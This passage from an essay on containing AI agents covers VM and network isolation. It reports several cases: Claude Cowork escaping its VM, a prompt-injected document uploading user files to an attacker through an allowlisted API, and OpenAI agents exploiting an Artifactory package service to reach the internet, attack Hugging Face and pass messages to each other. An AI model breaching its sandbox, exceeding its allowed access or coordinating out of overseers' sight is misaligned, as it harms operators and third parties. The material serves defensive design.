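Even a 125-millisecond start is too slow for some Lambda requests, so Amazon keeps a few machines running in advance. The average number it needs is the number of new machines requested per second multiplied by the starting time in seconds. At eight requests a second, it needs 8 × 0.125, or one spare machine. A harness that started 80 sandboxes a second would need ten.

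### Virtual machines on a user's computer

Firecracker gives each virtual machine a virtual disk instead of a shared folder. File systems are large and complex, and sharing one would expose more of the host's kernel to attack. An agent for office work can't easily do without shared folders, because its users want it to edit the documents on their own computers.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes Claude Cowork, an agent whose first version ran in a full virtual machine. Anthropic intended the machine to have access only to the folder the user had selected and Claude's own settings. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* covers a July 2026 report by researchers at Accomplish AI, who reached private files elsewhere on a Mac from inside the virtual machine. According to Techzine, the newest version avoids this route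 by running in the cloud by default.

The virtual machine also caused practical problems. If it failed to start, Cowork did not work and could not even help the user find the fault. Anthropic therefore moved the harness outside the virtual machine and kept only code execution inside. It also moved local tool servers outside, partly because some had to work with databases and other programs on the host. A compromised tool server can now do whatever the user's account allows, as in most other agents.

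Companies that wanted to watch for attacks also complained that their security software could not see Claude, because the boundary between Claude and the host blocked visibility in both directions. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### What an allowed address permits

Removing network access protects data that has to be in a sandbox, since stolen data is of little use to an attacker until it gets out. In a February 2026 exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt with instructions to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 trials. Anthropic's other defences were designed to detect actions that the user had not wanted, but here the user had supplied the instructions. Blocking network access would have kept the credentials from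 leaving the sandbox regardless of who gave the instructions.

Most agents need some network access, so operators usually permit a list of addresses. Cowork's allowlist included Anthropic's API, which the product needs to work, but that API also accepts file uploads to any Anthropic account. Outside researchers showed that a malicious document containing an attacker's key could make Claude upload the user's files to the attacker's account. The filter allowed the upload because the API's address was on the list.

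Anthropic now suggests thinking of an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because it gives access to every function available at that address. In Miller's terms, the operator has given the program an object with hundreds of methods when it needed only a few.

A service that the sandbox can reach may be able to contact computers that the sandbox cannot. Under Lampson's transitivity rule, the operator must either trust the service or confine it too. Even an internal service that belongs to the operator can be a risk, because a program that takes control of it gains all of its connections.

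### OpenAI's package service

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation had no direct internet access but could contact a package service. They reached the internet through that service and then broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, each agent worked in its own container, with tools such as a command line and Python. OpenAI had blocked direct connections to the public internet. It still allowed access to an internal copy of JFrog's Artifactory, which stores and supplies software packages, because many tasks required installing them. Some tasks could also use a web cache that fetched pages under central rules.

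The block on direct connections worked as intended, even against an agent that had taken control of the virtual machine around its container. But Artifactory had wider network access than the agents, and the agents gained that access through flaws in Artifactory.

The service also connected the agents to one another, even though OpenAI had put them in separate containers. Many of them shared a single set of credentials for the service and could store files there, so they could leave messages for other agents without exploiting any flaw. This is one of the leaks that Lampson listed in 1973.

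OpenAI had already found an earlier compromise and spent 5 and 6 July removing the shared credentials from new work, blocking the vulnerable parts of Artifactory and limiting the kinds of request agents could make. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and from 8 July agents used a different, previously unknown flaw. The repairs had closed one route through Artifactory, but it was still a large program with more network access than its users.

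On 20 July OpenAI made much broader changes. It required microVMs for all work in that environment, at first denied every outgoing connection, and blocked Artifactory before removing it completely. The microVMs should make it harder for an agent to take over the machine it runs on. MicroVMs alone would not have closed the route through Artifactory, because the agents had permission to contact it. gVisor's developers also warn, more generally, that an attacker does not have to escape a container if a vulnerable service is within reach.

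OpenAI's longer-term rules forbid high-risk work from accessing the internet, either directly or through another service, except through a cached internet service for tasks that need it. Independent network controls apply at the sandbox and at the surrounding cluster of machines, and OpenAI says it has added protections to stop a compromised program from changing these controls. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the remaining services.

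These changes address the mistake better than a stronger container would. But the cache now has Artifactory's role, so its network access and resistance to attack matter just as much.

### Mirrors, proxies and no exceptions

Operators have several ways to deal with a service that an agent seems to need.

| Remedy | What a compromised component can still do | What the operator gives up |
|---|---|---|
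| Offline mirror | use any stored package and attack the mirror | new packages until someone copies them in |
| Narrow proxy | make any request the proxy accepts | unusual requests, and time spent maintaining the rules |
| No exceptions | put data or false results in its output | downloads and live information |

An *offline mirror* contains packages that the operator copied in advance, and it has no internet connection. A live mirror fetches missing packages on request, so it needs internet access. An attacker who takes over an offline mirror cannot use it to send data to the internet, but might still use it to pass messages or alter packages that other agents install. Giving each sandbox its own read-only copy would prevent both.

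Relying on a package mirror causes little trouble for a coding agent whose project already lists its packages, but an agent that tries out unfamiliar libraries would often find one missing. Someone also has to keep the mirror up to date, or agents will go on installing packages with known flaws.

A *narrow proxy* lets an agent use a live service but accepts only certain requests. Anthropic fixed Cowork's upload problem with one. The proxy passes a request to Anthropic's interface only if it carries the token issued to that virtual machine, so an attacker's key no longer works. It also blocks options that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere, which limits what the agent can reach through them.

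Anthropic put this proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other customers. A program that took over the guest kernel could presumably interfere with the proxy. Anthropic also says that gVisor and the virtual machine software have been dependable in its products, but the network filter it wrote itself failed. Operators should probably keep such a proxy's rules very simple, like the check for a token.

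Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports a flaw in Vercel Sandbox's network filter that could let an agent leak data through an approved server. No fix was available in mid-October 2026.

If the network is blocked without exceptions, the operator does not have to judge which requests are safe. The sales report can run this way because its data and packages are in place before it starts. The cloud version of Codex similarly disconnects the network after setup. Stolen data can still leave if the harness reads the program's output and passes it to a tool with network access.

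An agent without internet access may also be given a task that requires it. In May 2026, OpenAI asked an agent to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which the agent could not reach. The agent attacked Artifactory to try to get internet access. OpenAI later found that such probing was particularly common in training when expected tools or internet access were missing or broken.

Impossible tasks seem to have a similar effect even when the network is not the obstacle. In the July evaluation, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages to one another. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join in when they had longer to work. An operator who removes the network should therefore check that the tasks are possible without it, and give the agent a way to stop and report any that are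 not.
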